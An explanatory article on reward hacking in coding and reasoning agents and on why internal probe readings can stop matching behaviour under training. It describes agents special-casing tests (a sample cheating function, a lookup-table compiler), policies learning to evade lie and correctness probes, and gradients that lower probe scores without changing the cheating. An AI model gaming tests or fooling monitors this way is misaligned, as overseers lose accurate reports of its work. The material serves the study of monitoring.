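# Reward hacking in agents whose internal probe readings and behaviour come apart

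## Agents, rewards and internal probes

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score in training without doing the task the score is meant to measure. For instance, a coding agent may learn to write programs that pass their tests but do not work. Developers mostly look for such behaviour in an agent's output, but they can also look inside the network. A language model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text, and a small classifier called a probe can often use those numbers to detect whether the text is honest, harmful or an attempt to cheat. However, training can produce an agent that behaves badly but still has good probe readings. This matters because good readings are attractive as evidence of good behaviour, since probes take little compute to run and coding agents now write more than anyone can review.

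### Policies and proxy rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model being trained is called the policy. It turns an input into an output or, in an agent, into a series of actions such as editing files and running commands. For each problem, the policy produces several answers, a grader scores them, and an update to the network's weights makes the higher-scoring answers more likely next time. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses a version of GRPO, a common algorithm for this, that weights each answer by the difference between its score and its group's average. If two of eight answers pass the tests and score 1, and the other six score 0, the average is 0.25. The update then makes each passing answer more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each failing answer less likely, with a weight of 0.25.

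The score does not depend on how the two answers passed. It is a proxy reward, which means it stands in for what the designers want, here a working program. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) mentions other proxies, such as user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and benchmark scores, which stand in for competence. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) defines reward hacking as a policy earning high reward without completing the intended task. Training reinforces reward hacking just as it would reinforce a real solution.

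Special-casing the tests is among the simplest hacks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes a small Python exercise: write a function that checks whether one list contains another as a sublist. The prompt shows three tests. For the list [2, 4, 3, 5, 7], the function should return False for [3, 7], True for [4, 3] and False for [1, 6]. This program passes all of them:

```python
def is_sublist(lst, sublst):
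    return sublst == [4, 3]
```

It never looks at the first list. Given [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3] it returns False, which is wrong.

The same trick appears at a much larger scale in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), where one coding agent delivered a "compiler" that was really a 2,900-line lookup table of test inputs. The agents worked on 30 programming tasks with one set of tests visible and a second set hidden. The hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements. *SpecBench* measures hacking by the gap between the pass rates on the two sets. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points.

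In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on contest problems, using an incomplete and exploitable set of tests as the reward. They also scored the same answers on a complete set of tests that did not affect the reward. They counted an answer as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. During training, the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

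Released models still try to reward hack. Gui gave current coding models 20 hard tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects, in a sandbox with no network access and no trace of the finished fix. Nearly every model looked for the fix anyway, and some searched the whole disk.

### How a probe works

For each token (a word or piece of a word), each layer of the model computes an activation, a vector of often several thousand numbers that feeds the next layer. A linear probe turns an activation z into a single score, v·z + b. The direction v holds one weight for each number in the activation, v·z measures how far the activation extends along that direction, and b is a constant.

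A researcher needs labelled examples to find v and b. Shire and Kim (*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, 2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts, using 2,000 harmful and 2,000 benign examples. They ran every prompt through the model and averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens. They then fitted v and b by logistic regression on four fifths of the prompts and used the remaining fifth to choose the layer. The probe flags any prompt that scores above a threshold. To set the threshold, Shire and Kim scored a fresh set of benign prompts and chose the lowest score that no more than 1% of them reached.

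A simpler method than fitting a classifier is to compute the difference-of-means direction, which is the average activation of the examples with the property minus the average of those without it. Beigi and colleagues built their probes this way. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain that, with other factors held constant, the difference of means estimates how activations change when the property changes, whereas fitting a classifier may give a different direction because that direction separates the examples better.

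A non-linear probe might score higher than a linear one, but its success would be harder to interpret. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments in which researchers gave probes randomly assigned labels, which a probe could only memorise. Non-linear probes tended to do nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, while linear probes tended to do much worse on the random labels. A linear probe's success is therefore better evidence that the information was in the activations and not in the probe.

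### A worked example

In a simplified example, each activation has only two numbers. Programs A to D are honest, and programs E to H special-case their tests. The honest activations average (1, 1) and the cheating ones average (3, 2), so the difference-of-means direction is v = (2, 1). Setting b = −5.5 puts a score of zero halfway between the two averages, so zero can serve as the threshold. Program F, at (3, 2), scores 2·3 + 1·2 − 5.5 = 2.5.

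Now suppose that further training moves every activation by (−2, −1). Every score drops by 5.

| Program | Activation before | Score before | Activation after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (0, 1) | −4.5 | (−2, 0) | −9.5 |
| B, honest | (1, 0) | −3.5 | (−1, −1) | −8.5 |
| C, honest | (1, 2) | −1.5 | (−1, 1) | −6.5 |
| D, honest | (2, 1) | −0.5 | (0, 0) | −5.5 |
| E, cheat | (1, 1) | −2.5 | (−1, 0) | −7.5 |
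| F, cheat | (3, 2) | 2.5, flag | (1, 1) | −2.5 |
| G, cheat | (4, 2) | 4.5, flag | (2, 1) | −0.5 |
| H, cheat | (4, 3) | 5.5, flag | (2, 2) | 0.5, flag |

After training, the probe caught one cheat out of four instead of three, but its AUROC, the usual summary of a probe's quality, stayed at 0.875. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Here the cheat scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs of a cheat and an honest program, all except E against C and E against D. Training shifted every score by the same amount, so the ranking did not change. Lowering the threshold to −5 would catch F and G again, though not E, without flagging any honest program.

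Something similar happens in real models. Shire and Kim tested 16 model updates, mostly of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, by keeping their probes and thresholds fixed while replacing each model with a later public checkpoint. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973, but the share of harmful prompts it flagged fell from 0.738 to 0.365. In most of the other updates where the threshold failed, the probe instead flagged too many benign prompts. In the worst of these, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

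A probe's threshold can also fail when the model hasn't changed. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a probe for whether a video-language model has seen enough of a clip to answer a question. On new videos, with the model's weights unchanged, the probe still ranked cases better than chance (AUROC 0.65 to 0.76), but at its old threshold it marked almost every case as ready. So before blaming training for a failed threshold, a researcher has to rule out a change in the inputs.

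### When the reading and the behaviour disagree

For a probe that looks for something bad, such as cheating, a good reading is a score below the threshold. A behavioural audit separately determines whether the behaviour was good by checking what the agent did against ground truth, without using the probe. The held-out tests in *SpecBench* are one example. The probe reading and the audit result can each be good or bad, which gives four cases.

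| | Good behaviour | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reading** | Agreement: honest work, no flag | Dissociation: the agent cheats, no flag |
| **Bad reading** | Dissociation: honest work, false alarm | Agreement: the agent cheats, flag |

A dissociation is a mismatch between the probe reading and the observed behaviour on the property the probe is meant to measure. When the reading is bad but the behaviour is good, a reviewer loses some time to a false alarm. The case that matters for reward hacking is a good reading with bad behaviour, because a developer who trusts the probe has no reason to look further.

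The phrase "the property the probe is meant to measure" matters in that definition because a high reading can accompany good behaviour without anything having gone wrong. For example, a probe for harmful requests should give a high score when a user asks for something harmful and the model refuses. As Fel and colleagues point out, the model has to recognise the harm in order to refuse.

A low reading on a deception probe is not enough to rule out cheating. Beigi and colleagues follow one sorting problem through training. By step 40 the policy had stopped sorting and instead submitted an object that compares as equal to anything, which fools the tests. Its written reasoning treated this trick as a correct solution. At step 140 it submitted the same trick, but its written reasoning included an acknowledgement that this did not solve the problem. A deception probe that read low at step 40 might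 have been right about deception, even though the policy was cheating.

Probes also make mistakes that have nothing to do with training. In the worked example, the probe missed program E from the start, while the misses on F and G came from the training. Similarly, in the Mistral figures, the probe missed about 26 of every 100 harmful prompts before the update and about 37 more after it. That release changed parts of the model's configuration as well as its weights, so the extra misses can only be attributed to the release as a whole. A miss rate measured only after training combines both kinds of error, so a researcher also needs the rate from before training, measured with the same probe and threshold on comparable examples.

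Training can also make a probe miss more cheats without moving any activations. Suppose the activations in the example had stayed where they were, and training had instead taught the policy to write only cheats like E, which the probe missed from the start. The miss rate would rise from one in four to four in four, although every program would score the same as before.

A probe's reading can disagree with a model's behaviour without any intention to deceive. The disagreement can be an ordinary classifier error, or training can produce it because weight updates follow the reward. The sorting example suggests that a policy can learn a hack before its reasoning shows any sign of recognising it as one. Researchers call disagreement produced by training "obfuscation" or "circumvention", mostly in work where the probe's score was used in training. Fel and colleagues prefer "circumvention" because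 to them "obfuscation" suggests an intent to conceal, and they "would rather not lend intentions to backpropagation", the procedure that computes the weight updates. A reader can infer little about the mechanism from the choice of word, and nothing about whether the model had a plan.

Much of the confusion about probes comes from failing to distinguish what a network encodes, what it uses and what it expresses. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applications. The model encodes the applicant's gender if a probe can read it from the activations. It uses that information if changing the gender would change the applicant's score, and expresses it if it mentions gender in what it writes. A probe gives evidence about encoding only. As Belinkov explains, researchers fit the probe separately, after the model has finished training, so its success cannot show that the model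 relies on what the probe found. Probes have even learned to predict properties that were useless for the task on which the model trained. Evidence about use comes mainly from experiments that change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

Under reward pressure, a model's answers can differ from what its activations encode. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 3-billion-parameter model to judge whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules, but they rewarded the verdict "derivable" even without a valid proof. In the runs where honesty collapsed, the model answered "derivable" on most of the problems where the statement was not derivable. On the version of the task with shorter proofs, they could still recover the correct answer from the model's activations, using a linear probe fitted before the reinforcement learning.

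## How a probe score can influence training

Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded their model for its verdicts, not its probe readings. Other developers use probe scores in training. They can add the score to the reward, optimize it directly through weight updates, use it to label or filter training data, or use it to choose which trained model to keep. Each method puts a different kind of pressure on the readings.

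### Leaving the score out

If developers only record the probe score, the task reward alone determines the training updates. The probe may still miss more cheats as training continues, but this would be a side effect, because training doesn't reward the agent for lowering the score.

This condition is stricter than it sounds. Fel and colleagues point out that developers already create indirect pressure when they adjust rewards or training settings in response to hacks they observed. If a probe revealed those hacks, its score has indirectly influenced training.

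### Adding the score to the reward

The simplest way to use the score is to subtract it from the task reward. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) defines the new reward as r′ = r − L·s, where r is the task reward, s is the probe score and L is the penalty weight (written λ in the paper). The policy writes an answer, and the grader then computes r′ as a plain number.

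A probe can also supply most of the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained the model Gemma-3-12B to fix its own factual errors. When a probe flagged a claim, the model chose whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and other probes scored the retractions and corrections. Grading with these probes was about 90 times cheaper than having a larger model check the facts with web search. The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model, though only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model itself making fewer errors.

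Prasad and colleagues ran the policy's text through a frozen copy of the original model and took the reward scores from that copy. A given text therefore always received the same score, however training changed the policy's own activations.

Developers also have to decide how to combine the scores of individual tokens. Suppose a cheat takes up 10 tokens of a 1,000-token answer, and those tokens score 0.9 while the rest score 0.1. The maximum is 0.9, but the mean is only 0.108, so a policy could avoid a penalty on the mean by surrounding the cheat with harmless text.

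### Gradient through the probe

A probe's score depends on the activations, which depend on the weights. Backpropagation can therefore compute how to change the weights so that a given text scores lower. Fel and colleagues use one equation to show how this differs from using the score as a reward. With a single score s(y) for each answer y, and π(y) for the probability that the policy writes that answer, the gradient of the average score is

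∇E[s] = E[s(y) · ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s(y)]

E stands for the average over the policy's answers, and ∇ for the direction in weight space that increases a quantity fastest. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The two terms come from the product rule, because the average score sums probability times score over all possible answers, and the weights affect both factors. Fel and colleagues' full version sums scores over tokens and can give later tokens less weight, but it has the same two parts.

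The first term makes the policy less likely to sample high-scoring outputs. The second term changes the score of a fixed output by altering the activations it produces. For example, suppose a policy writes a hack with score 0.9 half the time and an honest program with score 0.1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. The first term can bring the average down to 0.1 by making the policy stop writing the hack. The second can reach the same average by lowering the hack's score to 0.1, while the policy writes it as often as before.

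When developers use the score only as a reward, they "detach" it, so backpropagation treats it as a constant and the second term disappears. Leaving it attached keeps both terms. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained with the score attached, including a version of Llama 3 8B trained through a harmfulness probe.

Training still changes the policy's activations when the score is detached. If the probe reads those activations, the same hack may score differently after a thousand updates. This drift is not a direct result of optimizing the score, but if it happens to lower a hack's score, the hack receives more reward from then on. Having the probe read a frozen copy of the policy prevents this. In Fel and colleagues' experiments with language models, the original probe stayed largely reliable when the score was used only as a reward,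 but lost much of its accuracy when gradients passed through the score.

### Three options under a penalty

The following example shows what a penalty can and cannot do when each output's score is fixed. A coding policy has three options: an honest solution that passes some of the tests, a hack that the probe detects, and a hack that it misses.

| Option | Task reward | Probe score | Reward after penalty | At L = 0 | At L = 0.5 | At L = 1 |
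|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.1L | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Visible hack | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 − 0.9L | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Hidden hack | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 − 0.1L | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

The visible hack receives less reward than the honest solution once L exceeds 0.5. The hidden hack has the same probe score as the honest solution, so the penalty reduces both rewards equally, and the hidden hack's reward remains 0.4 higher at every L.

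The hidden hack therefore gets the highest reward, but training can only reinforce answers that the policy samples. Suppose L is 1 and a group of eight answers contains six honest solutions and two visible hacks. The average reward is 0.4, so each honest solution gets a weight of 0.1 and each visible hack gets −0.3, and the policy becomes more honest. If a hidden hack replaces one of the visible hacks, the average rises to 0.5. The hidden hack then gets a weight of 0.4 and the honest solutions get zero, so the group no longer reinforces honesty.

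Whether a hidden hack turns up in training depends on the starting policy and on how much training explores. If the policy produces a hack in one of every million answers, a run of 100,000 answers has about a 10% chance of containing any. If the rate is one in 10,000, the same run will almost certainly contain some. Bhalla and colleagues note that post-training can hardly teach a behaviour that is too rare at the start without damaging other abilities.

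The policy may also reach the hidden hack in small steps, depending on the size of L. At L = 0.4, the visible hack still earns 0.64, against 0.56 for honesty, so the policy keeps hacking. A variant of the hack with a probe score of 0.7 would earn 0.72, and training would favour it. At L = 1, the visible hack earns so little that the policy may drop it before any such variant appears.

A KL penalty makes a rare hack less attractive by charging the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the starting policy. A coefficient β sets the price. Bhalla and colleagues give the policy that maximises the reward minus this charge:

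π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r′(y)/β)

Each answer's starting probability π₀(y) is multiplied by an exponential factor, and the results are then rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the starting policy is honest 90% of the time, writes the visible hack 9.9% of the time and the hidden hack 0.1% of the time. With L = 1, the best policies are:

| β | Honest solution | Visible hack | Hidden hack |
|---|---|---|---|
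| 0.2 | 97.7% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 94.1% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| 0.05 | 23.2% | under 0.1% | 76.8% |

Training multiplies the probability of the hidden hack relative to honesty by exp(0.4/β), which is about 7 at β = 0.2 and about 3,000 at β = 0.05. The probe penalty L cancels out of this factor, so raising it cannot replace a stronger KL penalty. These figures assume unlimited sampling, and a short run may never find the hidden hack.

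Backpropagating through the probe removes much of this protection. Training can then lower the visible hack's score from 0.9 to 0.1 while the policy still writes the same program, so the policy does not need to discover a new hack. The KL penalty compares only output probabilities, so it does not penalise a change in activations that leaves those probabilities the same. In practice, though, the same weights produce both the activations and the outputs, and a large change to the activations will usually change the outputs too.

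### Labelling and filtering data

Developers can also apply the probe to the data before training the policy. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a set of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. They fitted a probe to the true labels of 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. As in the three-option example, an undetected lie earned the most (2), followed by a truthful answer (1) and a detected lie (−1). The labels ranked undetected lies above the truth about 73% of the time.

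Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and GRPO. DPO learns from the fixed pairs of answers, without sampling new ones. For GRPO, they first trained a reward model on the labels, then used it to score new answers from the policy. The labels therefore act as an indirect reward in GRPO, because the reward model has learned to reproduce the probe's classifications.

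The results fit the account of exploration and the KL penalty. GRPO produced policies that lied more than 85% of the time when the probe missed too many lies, while DPO policies lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong KL penalty pushed GRPO's deception rate towards zero, but when the penalty coefficient β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. With a probe that caught about 90% of lies, the KL penalty had much less effect. Cundy and Gleave suggest that undetected lies were then too rare for the reward model to learn to reward them. A policy may therefore fail to learn a hack either because it never samples one or because the reward model doesn't reward it.

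Filtering removes training examples that score too high on the probe. The policy cannot adapt these examples to the filter because they already exist, but it still learns from whatever the probe misses. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. For traits spread across a whole answer, removing individual tokens suppressed the trait less reliably than subtracting the trait's probe score from the reward.

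Some behaviours may not show up in individual examples. Fel and colleagues studied a stage of preference training that makes the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model more sycophantic, meaning it gives in more often when a user disputes its answer. A language model judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the data. Removing 30,000 preference pairs flagged by a sycophancy probe reduced the behaviour only slightly, and subtracting the probe's score from the reward did no better.

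### Choosing between trained models

A developer may leave the score out of training and use it afterwards to choose which checkpoints or settings to keep. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this is much safer than training on the score. In the post's example, only 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass. A developer who discards each failure and tries another random method until a model passes therefore has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one, after five or six attempts on average.

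If the developer instead trains against the test, and a small change to the weights is enough to pass it, the chance stays near 10% by the post's estimate. This estimate is based on intuition about how training would behave, whereas the 50% follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule.

The example's assumptions are optimistic. If only 1% of models were aligned and they were twice as likely to pass as the others, selection would raise the chance of getting an aligned model to about 2%. The methods may also succeed or fail together, in which case repeated attempts add little. Developers also usually use earlier scores to choose the next method, which makes selection more like training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply, objects that an ordinary training objective already contains many proxies for alignment, so training and validation are less separate than the example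 suggests.

Selecting checkpoints by probe score can favour a change in encoding as easily as a change in behaviour. In the earlier example with eight programs, training lowered the average probe score from 0 to −5 without changing the programs. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest average score would choose the one on which the probe worked worse.

### Goodhart's law

Before training, low probe scores went with honest work, and all these routes rely on that pattern. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that such a pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, which often occur together.

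In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, selecting for high scores on an imperfect measure also selects for errors that raise the score. This applies when probe scores are used for filtering or for choosing between checkpoints. If a checkpoint's reading is its true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed, then on average only half of its lead over the other checkpoints is real. The checkpoint with the highest reading is still the most likely to be the best, but on average its reading overstates its quality.

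The extremal variant of Goodhart's law applies when developers use the probe score as a reward. Optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs unlike the examples on which they fitted the probe, and a low score on those outputs may no longer indicate honest work. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this variant harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation increases. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the damage depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. If very large gaps are common enough, pushing the measure further harms the goal rather than just failing to help it. This suggests that a few outputs on which a probe is badly wrong can matter more than its AUROC on typical examples.

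Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention on the system breaks the link between measure and goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example of metric manipulation, a teacher changes students' grades without improving their learning. The second term of the gradient similarly lowers the probe's score for a cheat without changing the cheating behaviour.

The adversarial variant requires an agent that has its own goals and reacts to the measure. The standard example, possibly a legend, is that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. If a policy counts as an agent responding to an incentive, then rewarding low probe scores fits this variant too. A policy that knew about a probe and worked to pass it would also fit, even if the developers never trained on the score. In the three-option example, the policy doesn't need to know about the probe.

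Any training can shift a policy's encoding as a by-product. The table shows what the probe score itself can favour.

| Route | What the score can favour changing |
|---|---|
| No use of the score | Neither |
| Reward or penalty, score from a frozen copy | Outputs |
| Reward or penalty, score from the policy's own activations | Outputs; drift in the encoding can then alter later scores |
| Gradient through the probe | Both outputs and encoding |
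| Labelling or filtering data | Outputs |
| Selection of checkpoints or settings | Both, wherever the candidates differ |

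## Outputs that score well without the behaviour the probe stands for

When the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, each text has a fixed score, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing different text. Ideally the new text is more honest or accurate. But a probe also responds to features that merely accompanied honesty or accuracy in its training examples, such as a careful tone, and the policy can learn to produce those instead. The probe then gives a good reading for bad behaviour, even if the encoding has not changed.

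A probe can separate its training examples perfectly and still score a wrong solution as highly as a correct one. Suppose a correctness probe adds 2 points for a correct solution and 1 point for each sign of careful working. In the training examples, correct solutions show one to three signs and wrong solutions show at most one. Correct solutions then score 3 to 5 and wrong ones score 0 or 1, so the AUROC is 1. But a wrong solution with three signs, which the training examples don't include, would score 3, the same as a correct solution with one sign.

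### What else a probe responds to

Researchers look for such features by testing probes on examples where the usual pattern is reversed. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) did this with truth and lie probes from earlier work, mainly on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. In one test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 and requires the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the format, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. All but one of the earlier probes usually ranked the wrong answers as more truthful, and the exception gave inverted rankings on other tests. A probe built to Cundy and Gleave's design had an AUROC of 0.032 here, although it reached 0.90 when the model played characters with false beliefs. It had apparently learned to detect compliance with instructions along with truth.

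von Klinski and colleagues then fitted a new probe on data that included instructions to answer wrongly, so that compliance no longer went with truth. Its AUROC on the brackets test was 1.000. Removing the known correlates may still leave others, though. On the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, one earlier probe was nearly perfect on the brackets test and two similar ones, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt.

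If two properties always occur together in the training examples, the labels cannot determine which one the probe reads. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this problem with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 until it lied to the rival every time. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals.

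With an ally, the true bit is also the answer expected in the game, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. With a rival, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1, and 0.006 for truth means 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 for truth, but it had about twice as many examples and may have read a copy of the bit retained from the prompt. The result is therefore weak evidence about truths that a model has to work out. More generally, a developer who fits a probe only on well-behaved examples cannot tell from its accuracy on them what it will read when the model misbehaves.

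Correlates also cause false alarms. *Position* (2026) tested published deception probes on sarcasm and on deceptive lines that a model was only reciting or translating. The probes often flagged these harmless texts.

### Labels that record what looks true

More varied examples can separate truth from formatting, but separating truth from the labeller's beliefs is harder. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain this difficulty with an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show it still in place. To predict that video correctly, the model must somehow represent the tampering, and the problem is extracting that information from the model.

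The obvious method is to train an extra output, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the answers for simple cases that they fully understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator converts the model's own picture of events into human terms. After the theft, it answers no.
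- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. After the theft, it answers yes.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in simple cases. If people label 1,000 cases and the camera footage misleads them in 20, the direct translator's answers differ from 20 labels and the human simulator's match them all, so training favours the simulator. If people make no mistakes, both fit the labels equally well, and Christiano and colleagues say it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find".

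*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves formal versions of both claims for an idealised agent that acts optimally however its environment changes. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every such agent ends up giving the answers the evaluator would approve. If the evaluator is perfect in training but makes mistakes elsewhere, a training method that does not favour one capable agent over another may still produce the simulator. The theorems cover feedback that depends only on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues leave feedback from a model's internals to future work.

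If reviewers label programs as working or broken and regularly miss subtle bugs, a probe for "would pass review" fits their labels better than a probe for "works". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly warns that a probe fitted to human labels may capture the labelling choices rather than the model's own representation of what is true.

A linear probe offers some protection because it is more limited than the reporter in the vault. It cannot reproduce a reviewer's reasoning, so it can track the reviewer's opinion only if the activations already encode something like that opinion. This seems plausible for a model trained on human text and then on human approval. Rewarding the policy with a probe that tracks the reviewer's opinion would have much the same effect as rewarding it with the reviewer's verdict, so a program that fools the reviewer would still receive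 full reward.

The next two experiments avoid this problem because the researchers knew the true label of every example they used to fit the probe. The policies still learned to score well while behaving badly.

### A correctness probe as the only reward

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine three or four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, given 97, 11 and 46 and a target of 62, it can answer 97 − 46 + 11. A program called the verifier gives 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 0 if there is no readable answer.

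The starting model had already been trained on worked examples. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning on the verifier's score, its accuracy on a small test set rose from 28.6% to 53.5%. A linear probe, fitted afterwards to predict whether the answer would be correct, read the activation at the token where the model finishes its reasoning, just before the answer. Its AUROC was about 0.98 on 406 held-out problems. When the model wrote 16 answers to each problem and the probe chose one, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%.

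Yeung and Ramaswamy next used the probe's estimated probability of correctness as the only reward. The verifier still scored every answer, but its score had no effect on training. Run A started from the model they had fitted the probe on, and run B started from the earlier model, which had not yet undergone any reinforcement learning.

| Step | Run A: probe score | Run A: accuracy | Run B: probe score | Run B: accuracy |
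|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.863 | 0.190 |
| 30 | 0.553 | 0.525 | 0.925 | 0.207 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.957 | 0.215 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.990 | 0.166 |

For the first 20 steps of run A, the probe score increased and accuracy held steady, so an early check would have found nothing wrong. Accuracy then fell to 0.321 while the probe score rose to 0.991. In run B, accuracy had already dropped by step 20.

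The "accuracy" in the table appears to be the verifier's average score, which includes the 0.1 for readable wrong answers, so the true rates at the end were probably lower. On a separate set of problems, the first answer was correct 23.6% of the time after run A, down from 55.0% for its starting model. After run B, it was correct 7.3% of the time, down from 29.0% for its starting model.

To find out what had raised the score, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock reasoning phrase in 8,000 outputs from the end of run B. The phrases included "step by step", numbered steps and claims to have checked the result. They compared the counts with those from the model they had fitted the probe on.

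| Measure | Model used to fit the probe | End of run B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60.7% | 7.7% |
| Outputs with at least three kinds of phrase | 15.1% | 100% |
| Wrong outputs with at least three kinds | 12.5% | 100% |
| Correlation between phrases and correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |

In the probe's training data, the phrases had been a moderately good sign of a correct answer. By the end of run B, they appeared whether or not the answer was correct. In one output, the model had to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, and it answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

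This is good evidence that the policy learned the style without the arithmetic, but weaker evidence that the style caused the high scores. The table compares run B with a model other than the one it started from. Yeung and Ramaswamy also don't report adding the phrases to wrong answers to see whether the score rises. Run A reached the same probe score by giving many answers in one output, and they did not publish a phrase count for it.

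Drift in the encoding could also have raised some of the scores, because the probe's activations came from a copy of the policy that Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded from the latest checkpoint in each round.

They also tested whether the probe's direction influenced the answers. They added a multiple of that direction to the activation at the end of the reasoning and let the model continue, then repeated this with a random direction for comparison. Each test used about 100 partly written solutions.

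| Size of the push | Before run A: probe direction | Before run A: random direction | After run A: probe direction | After run A: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 57.7% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |
| 1.0 | 59.8% | 57.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| 2.0 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

Before run A, pushing along the probe direction did no better overall than pushing along a random one. After run A, it did 8.3 percentage points better at a push of 1.0. A second direction, which also predicted correctness but which training had not rewarded, showed no such advantage. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training made the rewarded direction a partial cause of the model's answers.

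The data hardly support that conclusion. Pushing along the probe direction raised accuracy by only 1.6 points over no push. Most of the 8.3-point gap between the probe and random directions comes from the drop in accuracy with the random direction. With about 100 solutions in each condition, the standard error of that gap is roughly 6 points if the two samples are independent. At a push of 2.0, the probe direction did worse than the random one.

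### Limiting what the probe can reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy tried two ways of using the probe in training without letting it reward wrong answers on its own. In the first, they multiplied the probe's score by the verifier's, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. The first answer in an output was then correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% after ordinary training on the verifier. In the second, the policy wrote eight outputs for each problem, and only the four with the highest probe scores contributed to the update, with the verifier's score as their reward. This gave 59.8% and cut the average number of answers per output from 1.83 to 0.91. Neither gain in accuracy was statistically significant when they counted only one output per problem.

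A third variant exists only as code and a theoretical argument. The algorithm normally compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. This variant would instead compare the reward with the other answers' average probe score. An answer's own probe score would then have no effect on its update, so the policy would gain nothing by raising it.

All three variants need a verifier, so they show how a probe might supplement a reliable check but not how it could replace one. The multiplied reward still favours the style the probe scores highly among correct answers, and a correct answer with a probe score below 0.1 could receive a lower reward than a wrong one.

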